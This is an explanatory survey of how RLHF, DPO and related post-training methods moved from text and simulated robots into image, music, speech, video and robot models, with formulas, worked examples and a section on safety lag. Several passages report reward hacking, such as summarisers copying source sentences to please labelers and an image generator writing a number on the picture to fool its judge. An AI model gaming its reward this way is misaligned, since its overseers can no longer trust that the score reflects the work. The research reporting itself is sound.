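# How fast training techniques spread across modalities, and why safety practice lags behind

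## Background: post-training, modalities and what counts as spread

Developers build most modern AI models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns patterns from a very large collection of text, pictures, sound or other data. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves, such as whether it answers the question asked, draws what the caption describes, or closes a robot's gripper at the right moment. Three post-training methods have become especially common: RLHF, DPO and GRPO. Researchers developed RLHF in games and simulated robotics, and DPO and GRPO in language models. They now use all three on models that produce images, sound, video and robot movements. Developers also have to extend tests and protections against harm to these models, and a common claim is that they do so late.

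Pre-training is the expensive stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which only continues the text it is given. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1, Meta's language model, with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A post-trained model, Tülu 3, answers in a sentence, adds the dates of Bush's two terms and stops. Post-training takes a good deal of human labour but much less computing power than pre-training, which helps explain why its methods spread. A university group that cannot afford pre-training can download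 an existing base model and try a new method on it.

### One example in three modalities

A modality is a kind of data that a model takes in or produces, such as text, images, sound, video or robot actions. The basic vocabulary of post-training is the same in all of them. One basic term is "preference pair", which means a request, two answers to it and a label showing which answer is better. In Lambert's example, someone asks a model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One answer talks about the Apollo program and the collection of samples. The other explains that people built a special rocket, and that two astronauts walked around and came home safely. Most people would choose the second answer for a child, so it gets the label.

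Preference pairs can be made from pictures and videos as well as from written answers. For the caption "a red cup to the left of a plate", the pair could be two pictures, one of which has the cup on the wrong side. For a robot arm told to pick up the cup, it could be videos of two attempts, one that lifts the cup and one that knocks it over. In each case, the judge doesn't have to write down a rule for what makes an output good. This is the main attraction of the approach, because plenty of goals are easy to recognise but very hard to specify.

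Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output or action. Before training, the policy might give the textbook answer seven times in ten and the rocket answer the other three. Training changes those probabilities. The reward is a number given to each output, with better outputs getting higher numbers. It can come from a fixed check, such as whether the cup left the table, or from a reward model, which is a second model trained, usually on preference pairs, to predict which output people would choose.

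In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on human comparisons and then train the policy to score well on it. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy produces several outputs for one prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

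### Three ways of producing output

Language models mostly write one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text, often a piece of a word, and the model predicts each one from those before it. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Developers can also split sound and pictures into tokens. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the image generator inside ChatGPT as autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each piece of its output from the pieces before it, and contrasts it with the company's earlier DALL·E, which makes images by removing noise.

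Most image and video generators, and many sound generators, work by removing noise. During training, developers add random noise to real pictures and the network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many small steps; Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a widely used image generator, takes 40 by default. These generators are called diffusion models or, in a newer variant that learns a path from noise to picture, flow models. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that reinforcement learning treats the steps as a chain of decisions, with a reward only when the picture is finished.

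A vision-language-action (VLA) model controls a robot by taking camera images and an instruction and returning movements. The movements change the scene, and the model then receives new images. A text prompt stays fixed while a model answers it, but an early mistake by a robot changes what it has to deal with afterwards. *π_RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes robot models such as OpenVLA, which can output actions as tokens, from the π series, which produces short sequences of future actions by removing noise.

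Models in the same modality can produce their output in different ways, even in text. LLaDA, a language model, starts with a fully masked answer and fills in the words over repeated passes. The mechanism probably matters more than the modality for how techniques spread. According to Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning for robots was at first largely confined to models like OpenVLA because the existing algorithms did not work on models that produce actions by removing noise, although both kinds of model control the same sort of arm.

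### What goes in and what comes out

A chat model that describes photographs has images as an input modality. An image generator that works from captions has them as an output modality. The term *visual AI* covers both, so they are easy to confuse. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey of the visual side of the field, puts language models that read images, image and video generators, models that do both, and robot models on four separate tracks of its timeline. The distinction matters when dating a technique's spread, because a technique made for text needs little change to work on a model that reads images but answers in text. Its use there is therefore weak evidence that it can train a model to generate images.

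Risks also differ by modality, and between inputs and outputs. A user can upload a photograph of a real person in order to humiliate them, and a generated photograph can pass for evidence of something that never happened. OpenAI's addendum lists harmful alterations of photographs among the new risks, along with pictures that contain instructions for making weapons. At launch, users could not edit uploaded photorealistic pictures of children, but could generate photorealistic children from text, subject to the company's other policies. A model that produces speech might imitate someone's voice, which a model that only transcribes speech cannot do. A robot's output is physical force, which can injure someone without anyone having to read or believe anything first.

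### What a technique needs in a new modality

Moving one of these methods to a new kind of output depends on four things:

1. Varied samples: the policy has to give different outputs for the same prompt, or there is nothing to compare.
2. A usable probability: developers have to be able to compute, at least roughly, how likely the policy was to produce a given output, since training works by changing that likelihood.
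3. A score: something has to rank the outputs, whether a person, a rule or a reward model.
4. Cheap samples: training may use up a great many outputs, so each must cost little time and money.

DPO is the least demanding of the three methods. Developers can collect the pairs beforehand, so the policy doesn't have to generate anything during training, and the comparison replaces a numerical score. DPO still needs the probability the policy assigns to each output, but some image methods avoid this requirement by calculating directly how each change to the generator would affect the reward.

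Models that generate token by token produce varied outputs whose probabilities are easy to compute. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flow-GRPO* that flow models lack both properties. Once the starting noise is fixed, the usual sampler follows a single path to a single picture, and computing the probability of a step along that path takes a lot of computation. They solved both problems by adding a controlled amount of randomness at every step, making each step a draw from a bell curve with a simple formula. Chen and colleagues then adapted this method for robots. Text models that fill in masked words have a related problem, and much of the work on them that Ma and colleagues review consists of better ways to estimate the missing probabilities.

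Scoring outputs is a harder problem. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem or run the tests on a piece of code, but it can only partly check a picture. To train a generator on counting and arrangement, Liu and colleagues ran an object detector over each picture. For lettering on signs, they counted the character edits between the requested and drawn text. For general appeal, they relied on PickScore, a reward model built from human comparisons. Video with sound needs even more scores. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) describes a generator whose training combined eight automatic scores for the picture, the sound and the match between them.

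Every such score is open to reward hacking, in which a model raises the score without doing what it was meant to measure. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on human preference without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the images kept their quality but lost most of their variety.

Scoring is hardest for robots. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, reviewed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and found a trade-off between how easy a verdict is to get and how far it can be trusted. A verdict from a person watching the robot best reflects the purpose of the task but is hard to get. A signal taken from the model's own uncertainty is very easy to get, but it describes the model and gives little direct information about the task. The verdict may also have to come before the task ends, since one wrong movement can damage the hardware.

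Real-world trials also take time, so developers look for substitutes. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a robot model that did all its reinforcement learning in a simulator, with success or failure as the only score. Its success rate in that simulator rose from 70.8% to 73.7%. On a separate benchmark with moving objects, which was not used in this stage of training, it rose from 25.7% to 26.6%, a gain too small to show how well such training transfers. Developers of image generators can save time more easily. Liu and colleagues used 10 cleaning steps instead of 40 during training, because rough pictures were good enough to learn from, and kept all 40 for the finished model.

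Of the four obstacles, variety and probability are mathematical, and once one group has published a solution for a type of generator, others can copy it. Scores and the compute needed for sampling have to be dealt with again for each new task.

### Safety practice

Safety practice means evaluations, safeguards and a release routine. An evaluation tests whether a model produces or enables harm. Evaluations include red-teaming, in which people search for inputs that cause bad behaviour. A safeguard is anything that prevents or limits harm, such as training a model to refuse, a filter, a mark identifying a picture as AI-generated, or a limit on a robot's movement. The release routine is what a developer does each time it releases a model. The developer publishes a document about the model, decides whether people can download it or only use it through the developer's service, and monitors it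 afterwards.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes the evaluation, safeguards and release routine for one product. OpenAI evaluated it with prompts designed to draw out forbidden images. With the main model, 1.09% of these prompts produced a forbidden image that got past the safeguards, compared with 1.64% for the previous version, but the difference was not statistically significant. The safeguards separately check the written request, any uploaded image and the finished picture, and an invisible watermark helps people trace where a picture came from. The release routine includes publishing the card, continuing to search for misuse and suspending offending accounts.

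Many of these protections are outside the model itself. If a developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, users can run it without the filters. Bengio and colleagues add that nobody can recall such a model and that its safeguards are easier to remove. A modality can therefore have careful protection in its leading commercial product and very little in the models people download.

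Post-training and safety overlap. A chat model's refusals come from post-training, so a technique that reaches a new modality may also work as a safety tool there, if somebody uses it for that purpose.

### Three marks of spread

"Spread" can mean that a technique has worked once in a new modality, that many groups use it there, or that it has gone into a product. *Flow-GRPO* is an example of the first sense. It presented the first use of online reinforcement learning, in which the model generates fresh samples as it trains, on flow models. A first paper shows that a technique can work in the new modality, at least for its authors and on the tasks they chose.

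Repeated use is stronger evidence of spread than a first paper. Ma and colleagues list 30 reinforcement-learning methods for text models that fill in masked words, dated from April 2025 to August 2026. LLaDA is among the base models for 27 of them, so the breadth is less than the count suggests. In speech, the first papers had appeared but repeated use had not yet followed when Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*. They found only a handful of works on speech, and their large table of methods has no entry marked as speech.

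Use in a product matters most to the public and is the hardest kind of spread to put a date on. Ma and colleagues list Stable Diffusion 3 and the video generators HunyuanVideo and Wan among large models whose developers used RLHF or DPO. Other companies disclose much less. The training section of the ChatGPT Images 2.5 card covers data sources and filtering but names no post-training method, so the omission of a technique from such a document is poor evidence that the developer didn't use it.

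The choice of mark also affects estimates of the safety lag, the time between a technique or capability arriving in a modality and a matching evaluation or safeguard arriving there. Measuring from the first paper on a technique to the first product with a safeguard will almost always make safety look slow, while measuring from a product to the first safety paper will make it look faster than it is. A fair comparison uses the same mark for both arrivals.

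## RLHF: from simulated robots to text, then to images, music and video

RLHF is the oldest of the three methods. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons to train simulated robots and software that plays Atari video games. Earlier researchers had trained simpler controllers this way. The 2017 team made the method work with deep neural networks, and with little enough human feedback to be practical for much harder tasks.

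The researchers' software picked pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy moving in a simulator. Contractors who had read a short description of the task chose the better clip of each pair, usually in three to five seconds. The researchers trained the reward model and the policy at the same time, and new clips to compare kept coming from the policy as it improved.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning, which used the true score. Each robot result with human feedback comes from a single training run, so small differences between tasks mean little. The Atari results were mixed. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the method beat a standard algorithm at the driving game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. It never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips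 of that game are confusing. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. This is a better demonstration of the method's purpose, because nobody had a formula for scoring a backflip.

The reward model needed new comparisons as the policy improved. In one test, the researchers had a program choose between clips, using only clips from the start of training. On Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies. The reward model had been trained only on clips of early play and could not rate later play accurately.

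### How comparisons become a score

To turn choices into numbers, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that resembles the rating system in chess. If outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

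For a robot clip, the score is the sum of the rewards at each moment in it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}})$$

If the reward model currently gives the rocket answer about the moon landing a score of 1.2 and the textbook answer 0.4, the difference of 0.8 means it predicts that a person will choose the rocket answer 69% of the time. If the person does, the loss is 0.37 and training moves the scores slightly further apart. If the person chooses the textbook answer, the loss is 1.17 and training pushes the scores the other way, more than twice as hard. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same result, and developers have to fix the zero point separately.

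### Text

The method reached language models 27 months later. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

A language model can produce a vast number of strings that its reward model has never seen, and some nonsense will score well by accident. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained the policy on a reduced reward:

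$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the model it started from. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from that starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This drift, averaged over the policy's answers, is called the KL divergence.

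In the moon-landing example, the policy initially gave the rocket answer 30% of the time. With no penalty, training would push that towards 100%, because the rocket answer has the higher score. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the policy has reached 90%, the rocket answer's reward after the penalty is 1.2 − 0.5 × log(0.9/0.3), or about 0.65. The textbook answer's is 0.4 − 0.5 × log(0.1/0.7), or about 1.37, so training makes the textbook answer more likely again. The two rewards are equal, at about 0.79, when the policy gives the rocket answer 68% of the time.

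Ziegler and colleagues took this penalty from Jaques and colleagues, who had used it in 2017 to train a music generator to follow rules of melody. This part of RLHF moved from music to text before anyone tried the full method on music.

The same project also showed how a model can exploit the people who judge it. Models trained on 60,000 comparisons to summarise articles and Reddit posts became "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the source. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some labelers seem to have used it as a quick check on accuracy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) responded by training their labelers closely and checking how often they agreed with the researchers. People preferred summaries from their model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to the human-written ones 61% of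 the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the human summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues also measured what happens when the penalty is too weak. They trained a series of policies that drifted increasingly far from the starting model. As the drift grew, people liked the summaries better at first, then less, while the reward model's predicted preference kept rising.

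*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended the method from single tasks to almost anything OpenAI's customers asked for. About 40 contractors first wrote model answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked four to nine outputs per prompt to train the reward model. The last stage used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. People preferred outputs from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

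### Images: the reward model

The reward model needed little change to work on pictures. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), published 13 months after InstructGPT, used the same loss as for text, with a picture in place of the written answer. Over two months, annotators ranked pictures for 8,878 prompts written by real users, producing 136,892 compared pairs. The trained reward model picked the same picture as people 65.1% of the time, compared with 54.8% for CLIP, a common measure of how well a picture matches its caption, and 50% for guessing.

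Training the generator was harder because, as Xu and colleagues pointed out, a diffusion model does not supply the probability of a whole output. Their method, reward feedback learning (ReFL), does not need that probability. Because the reward model is a neural network, ReFL can calculate how each part of a picture would have to change to raise the score, and pass that information back into the generator. The team found that after about 30 of the 40 noise-removal steps, the reward model could tell strong pictures from weak ones using a rough prediction of the finished picture. ReFL therefore stops at a random point in the last ten steps, scores the predicted picture and corrects the generator from there. When the researchers corrected only the last step, training was unstable and the results were bad.

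In human comparisons, the ReFL model beat the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 58.8% of the time. An earlier method from February 2023, which gives better pictures more weight in ordinary training, won 39.5% of its comparisons against the same model. The method's inventors had reported success on simple prompts about colours, counts and backgrounds, while Xu and colleagues tested it on messier prompts from real users.

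### Images: noise removal as a series of decisions

In May 2023, two teams working independently found a probability that reinforcement learning could use. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, called their method denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) called theirs *DPOK*. Both worked out the details of treating noise removal as a chain of decisions:

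1. At each step, the policy's situation consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture.
2. Its action is the slightly cleaner picture that comes next.
3. The sampler draws that picture from a bell curve of fixed width, centred on the network's prediction, so a simple formula gives its exact probability.
4. The reward comes only with the finished picture.

Multiplying the step probabilities gives the probability of a whole path from pure noise $x_T$ to the finished picture $x_0$, given the prompt $c$:

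$$p_\theta(x_0,\dots,x_T\mid c)=p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$$

The probability of the picture itself is still unknown, because many paths can lead to the same picture. Training can do without it. Write $\ell_t$ for the logarithm of the probability of step $t$, and $r$ for the reward of the finished picture. DDPO changes the network's parameters, $\theta$, in the direction

$$r\,\nabla_\theta\left(\ell_1+\ell_2+\dots+\ell_T\right)$$

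which makes every step on a well-rewarded path more likely. Suppose that, for one of the numbers that make up the picture, the network predicts 0.50 and the random draw gives 0.58. If the finished picture scores above the average for its prompt, training moves the prediction towards 0.58. If it scores below the average, training moves the prediction away. DDPO does this for all the numbers at all 50 steps, in rounds of 256 pictures.

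ReFL needs a differentiable reward model, whereas DDPO needs only a numerical score for the finished image. Black and colleagues could therefore train Stable Diffusion on the size of the compressed image file, on a predictor of beauty built from 176,000 human ratings, and on how closely another AI model's description of the picture matched the prompt. Only the beauty predictor involves human feedback, so DDPO is broader than RLHF. Training on the third score taught the generator to draw things it had never managed before, such as a dolphin riding a bike. It could not have learned this from that prompt alone, because it would have had no successes to reinforce, but progress on easier animals carried over. Nearly all the pictures also took on an unrequested cartoon-like style.

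Two of the paper's examples show the same weakness as the summaries. A model rewarded for pictures that are hard to compress eventually produced pure noise. Another was rewarded for drawing the right number of animals and learned to write the number on the picture. One of its images shows eight turtles with the words "sixx ttutttas", and the AI model that described the pictures read the text and reported six turtles. Black and colleagues had no general solution. They looked through the saved versions of each model by eye and kept the last one before the pictures began to deteriorate.

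Fan and colleagues did adopt the text researchers' remedy, a penalty for drifting from the original model. Ideally, the penalty would compare the finished pictures of the new and old models, but that again requires the unknown probability of a picture. They proved that the sum of the drift at each step is always at least as large as the drift in the finished pictures, and penalised that sum instead. On 104 everyday prompts, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55, while a separate score for beauty barely changed, from 5.39 to 5.43. For the prompt "Four roses", which is also a whiskey brand, the original model drew whiskey and the trained one drew flowers. Without the penalty, some pictures had garish colours and unnatural shapes.

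The penalty may not be necessary. Black and colleagues trained without one on Fan's four test prompts and got higher scores than Fan and colleagues had reported, though for one prompt the separate beauty score started to fall within 25,000 scored pictures. Black and colleagues also cited evidence from language models that a penalty may do no more than stopping training early. Either way, this remedy for a known failure of RLHF reached image generators in the same month as the reinforcement learning it was meant to correct.

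### Music and speech

Stiennon and colleagues named music and speech as possible uses of human feedback in September 2020, but the first music generator trained that way came in February 2024, nine months after DDPO, in *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024). The mathematics did not cause the delay, since it should have been easier for music than for images. MusicLM, Google's music generator, writes sound as tokens, so the probability of a whole clip is available just as it is for text. The more likely causes are the lack of a good enough generator, since MusicLM dates from 2023, and the lack of human comparisons of clips.

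Cideron and colleagues collected their comparisons by releasing MusicLM to the public. Each request produced two 20-second clips, and users could award a trophy to the one they preferred. The team didn't tell users what to listen for, counted only those who had played both clips, and collected 300,000 pairs. They then applied the method used for text, including the drift penalty. Excluding ties, listeners preferred the result to the original MusicLM 74% of the time. The figure was 83% for a version trained on automatic scores for sound quality and match to the caption, and a version trained on both kinds of reward beat every alternative.

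The music reward model predicted users' choices only 60% of the time. This sounds poor, but when members of the team judged 156 of the pairs themselves, they also agreed with the users 60% of the time. Reward models for other kinds of output show the same pattern:

| Output | Reward model agrees with people | People agree with people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 66.5% | 66.9% | Stiennon and colleagues |
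| Answers to instructions | 72.4% | 72.6% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Pictures | 65.1% | 65.3% | Xu and colleagues |
| Music | 60% | 60% | Cideron and colleagues |

The teams measured agreement in different ways, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But within each row, the reward model does about as well as another person would. A better network would raise agreement little, because differences in people's tastes limit it. A reward model can still be useful at 60% agreement, since training needs only the average taste, and individual disagreements partly cancel out over thousands of clips.

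The method spread from images to speech. *DLPO* (2024), published a year after DDPO, applied the same decision process to WaveGrad 2, a diffusion model that converts text to speech, and tested two ways of adding the drift penalty.

### Video, and current practice

Most video generators work by removing noise, as image generators do, so the methods for images carried over quickly. In December 2023, seven months after DDPO, *InstructVideo* presented the first reward training of a video diffusion model on human feedback. It used reward models trained on still images, which avoided the need to collect comparisons of videos, but those models had not been trained directly to judge motion.

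By 2025, RLHF was part of commercial video generation. *Seedance 1.0* (2025) describes a generator from the Chinese company ByteDance, whose developers scored videos on motion, appearance and match to the prompt. They trained it much as ReFL trains an image generator, by predicting the finished video partway through generation and directly raising its score. In their own tests, this worked better than DPO, PPO or GRPO. They alternated between improving the generator and improving the reward models, much as Christiano and colleagues had kept collecting new clips, and used the same kind of training on a second network that sharpens the video. After later work on the reward model, described in *RewardDance* (2025), Seedance 1.0 averaged 1.66 for how well its videos matched their text prompts, slightly ahead of Google's Veo 3.0 at 1.63. Kling 2.1, another Chinese model, scored 1.57.

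The early image results are now mainly of historical interest. Black, Fan and Xu all used versions of Stable Diffusion that newer generators have long since surpassed, and DDPO is now a baseline for testing newer methods, as in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026). That test trains on only two of the noise-removal steps to save memory. But the idea behind DDPO is still in use. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) starts from the same decision process and considers DDPO alongside GRPO, which *Flow-GRPO* had by then adapted to flow models.

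Research on reinforcement learning for images, video and 3D content has also grown quickly. In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models*, Liang, Fang and colleagues (2025) counted 13 papers across 2019 and 2020, and 91 from January 2024 through July 2025. Many of these use automatic scores in place of human comparisons. Kandinsky 6.0 Video followed the same trend in 2026, with eight automatic scores. Developers still use reinforcement learning, but people's judgments often reach the generator only through scoring models trained beforehand.

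## DPO: preference training without a reward model, in text, images, sound and robots

DPO has the same goal as RLHF but uses a single round of training on a fixed set of preference pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (May 2023).

Their derivation starts from RLHF's objective, which is the average reward minus the drift penalty. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stands for the starting model:

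$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

1. For any reward $r$, an exact formula gives the best policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A language model has too many possible answers for anyone to compute this sum.

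2. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

3. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two answers' rewards. Both answers have the same prompt and so the same $Z(x)$, which cancels.

4. Putting that difference into the usual reward-model loss, with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

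$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\left(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\right),\qquad s(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The policy also serves as the reward model. Its implied score for an answer, $s(y)$, depends on how much more likely the answer is under the policy than under the starting model.

### One pair with numbers

In the moon-landing example, the starting model gives the rocket answer 30% of the time and the textbook answer 70%. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the loss changes as follows when the policy makes the rocket answer more likely:

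| Probability of the rocket answer | Implied score gap | Implied share of people choosing it | Loss if the label favours the rocket answer | Loss if the label favours the textbook answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 68% | 0.80 | 69% | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| 90% | 1.52 | 82% | 0.20 | 1.72 |

If 69 people in 100 choose the rocket answer, the average loss is 0.69 at the start, 0.62 at 68% and 0.67 at 90%. Training therefore settles at 68%, as RLHF did with a reward model that predicted the same 69%. But if every label favours the rocket answer, the loss keeps falling until 100%. The penalty for drift then never stops the policy, so developers have to decide when to stop training.

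The loss also weights each pair in proportion to the probability that the policy currently gives to the wrong ordering, so the weight falls from 0.50 at the start to 0.31 at 68%. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model could degenerate without this weighting.

The DPO paper tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither method had used in training, DPO beat human-written summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%. The largest models had 6 billion parameters, so these results alone could not show that DPO would work on much larger ones. The paper ends by suggesting that DPO could also be used to train generative models in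 other modalities.

### Images: comparing errors instead of probabilities

A diffusion model doesn't supply the probability of a finished picture, which is an obstacle for DPO as it is for RLHF. Training on one whole path from noise to picture also takes a lot of memory. *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) reports that a path has 20 to 50 intermediate pictures that take up about 6 gigabytes each, or more than 100 gigabytes in all.

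Wallace and colleagues got around both problems with Diffusion-DPO, published in November 2023. *PopAlign* (2024), a paper on fairness in image generation, sets out the first two steps of their argument. Wallace and colleagues first attached the reward to the whole path, so that path probabilities could replace the unknown probability of the picture. They then used a standard inequality to replace the path with one randomly chosen step. This gives an upper bound on the original loss, and training lowers that bound.

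The last step is an approximation. The method doesn't work out how the model would have reached a given picture. It simply adds noise to the finished picture, as in pre-training, and measures how well the model predicts that noise. Majumder, Hsu and colleagues (2024), who used the method for sound in *Tango 2*, give the resulting loss, which in simplified notation is

$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\left(-B\left[(e^w-e^w_{\text{ref}})-(e^l-e^l_{\text{ref}})\right]\right)$$

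Here $e^w$ and $e^l$ are the model's squared errors on the preferred and rejected pictures, and the terms marked "ref" are a frozen copy's errors on the same noisy pictures. $B$ combines $\beta$ with some constants, and is large because the differences between these errors are tiny. Suppose the frozen copy's error is 0.1000 on both pictures, and training changes the model's error to 0.0997 on the preferred picture and 0.1001 on the rejected one. The bracket is then −0.0004. If $B$ is 2,000, the implied score gap is 0.8 and the loss is 0.37, the same as for the rocket answer at 68%.

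The model doesn't generate pictures during this training, so developers can use any existing collection of compared pictures. In the same month, Yang and colleagues published a different solution. They treated each noise-removal step as an action, as DDPO does, and applied a person's choice between two finished pictures to each step separately, so they didn't have to hold the whole path in memory. They needed pictures from the model itself, but they could train on problems that had no reliable automatic judge, such as deformed hands. They also used the method to make pictures safer.

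In later comparisons, Diffusion-DPO clearly improved automatic scores. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) tested it on SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, with prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of people's choices between pictures. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.51 to 0.76. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning reached only 0.58, which suggests that the rejected pictures carry useful information. A separate beauty score stayed at 5.99. All these scores come from models that predict people's taste, so they are weaker evidence than votes. In the paper's user study, people preferred the paper's own newer method to every alternative tested.

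### Sound: making the losers automatically

Majumder and colleagues brought DPO to text-to-audio generation in April 2024. Another team had already trained a sound generator with human feedback, in a project called BATON, but its annotators gave each sound a yes or a no instead of comparing pairs. Majumder and colleagues made their pairs without human judges. They started with Tango, a diffusion model that turns captions into sounds, and produced the losing sounds in three ways:

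1. They generated four sounds from the same caption, in some cases with different numbers of noise-removal steps. CLAP, a model that measures how well a sound matches a text, picked the winner, and the other three became losers.
2. They asked GPT-4 to make captions slightly wrong. "People cheering and race cars racing by" might become an audience cheering while horses gallop past. The sound made from the wrong caption became the loser for the original caption.
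3. For captions with several events, they had GPT-4 change the order or swap an event, so that a sewing machine might start before a man speaks instead of after.

They then used CLAP to discard pairs in which the winner matched its caption poorly, or the two sounds were too close or too far apart, which left 15,025 pairs. Training took about three and a half hours on two GPUs.

People rated sounds for 50 captions on a scale of 1 to 5, with at least four raters for each sound. The average rating for relevance to the caption rose from 3.77 to 4.07, and the average for overall quality rose from 3.81 to 3.99. These ratings matter more than the rise in the CLAP score, since CLAP was also used to choose the training pairs. But one measure of how closely the generated sounds resemble real recordings got slightly worse, and the error rate for the order of events fell only from 0.882 to 0.870, although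 about a third of the training pairs were meant to teach timing.

*TANGOFLUX* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, December 2024), by members of the same group, used the latest version of the model to generate new pairs for each round of training, instead of relying on a fixed set. The model produced five sounds for each of 20,000 captions, and the researchers used CLAP to choose the best and worst as a training pair. Over five rounds, this worked better than reusing old pairs, which stopped helping sooner and then made the model worse.

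Preference training reached speech at about the same time as other sounds. *SpeechAlign*, a paper on matching generated speech to human preferences, dates from April 2024 and is cited by *AlignDPO* (2026), a DPO method for text-to-speech. Like MusicLM, speech models that produce tokens supply exact probabilities. *Align-SLM* (2024) applied the text version of the loss to a model that continues spoken passages. Its developers chose DPO because they considered it computationally infeasible to score fresh speech during training, which would have meant running a sound synthesiser, a speech recogniser and a language model for every sample.

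### Robots: comparing whole attempts

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) had already trained policies for sequences of decisions directly from preferences, without reinforcement learning, in October 2023. A year later, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, applied DPO to OpenVLA, a robot model that outputs actions as tokens. The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its actions, so the DPO loss needs only a sum over the steps:

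$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{attempt})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{attempt})}=\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid o_t)}$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot's camera shows at step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action the robot takes. A preference between two attempts therefore affects every action in both, and people don't have to rate single movements, which are hard to judge out of context.

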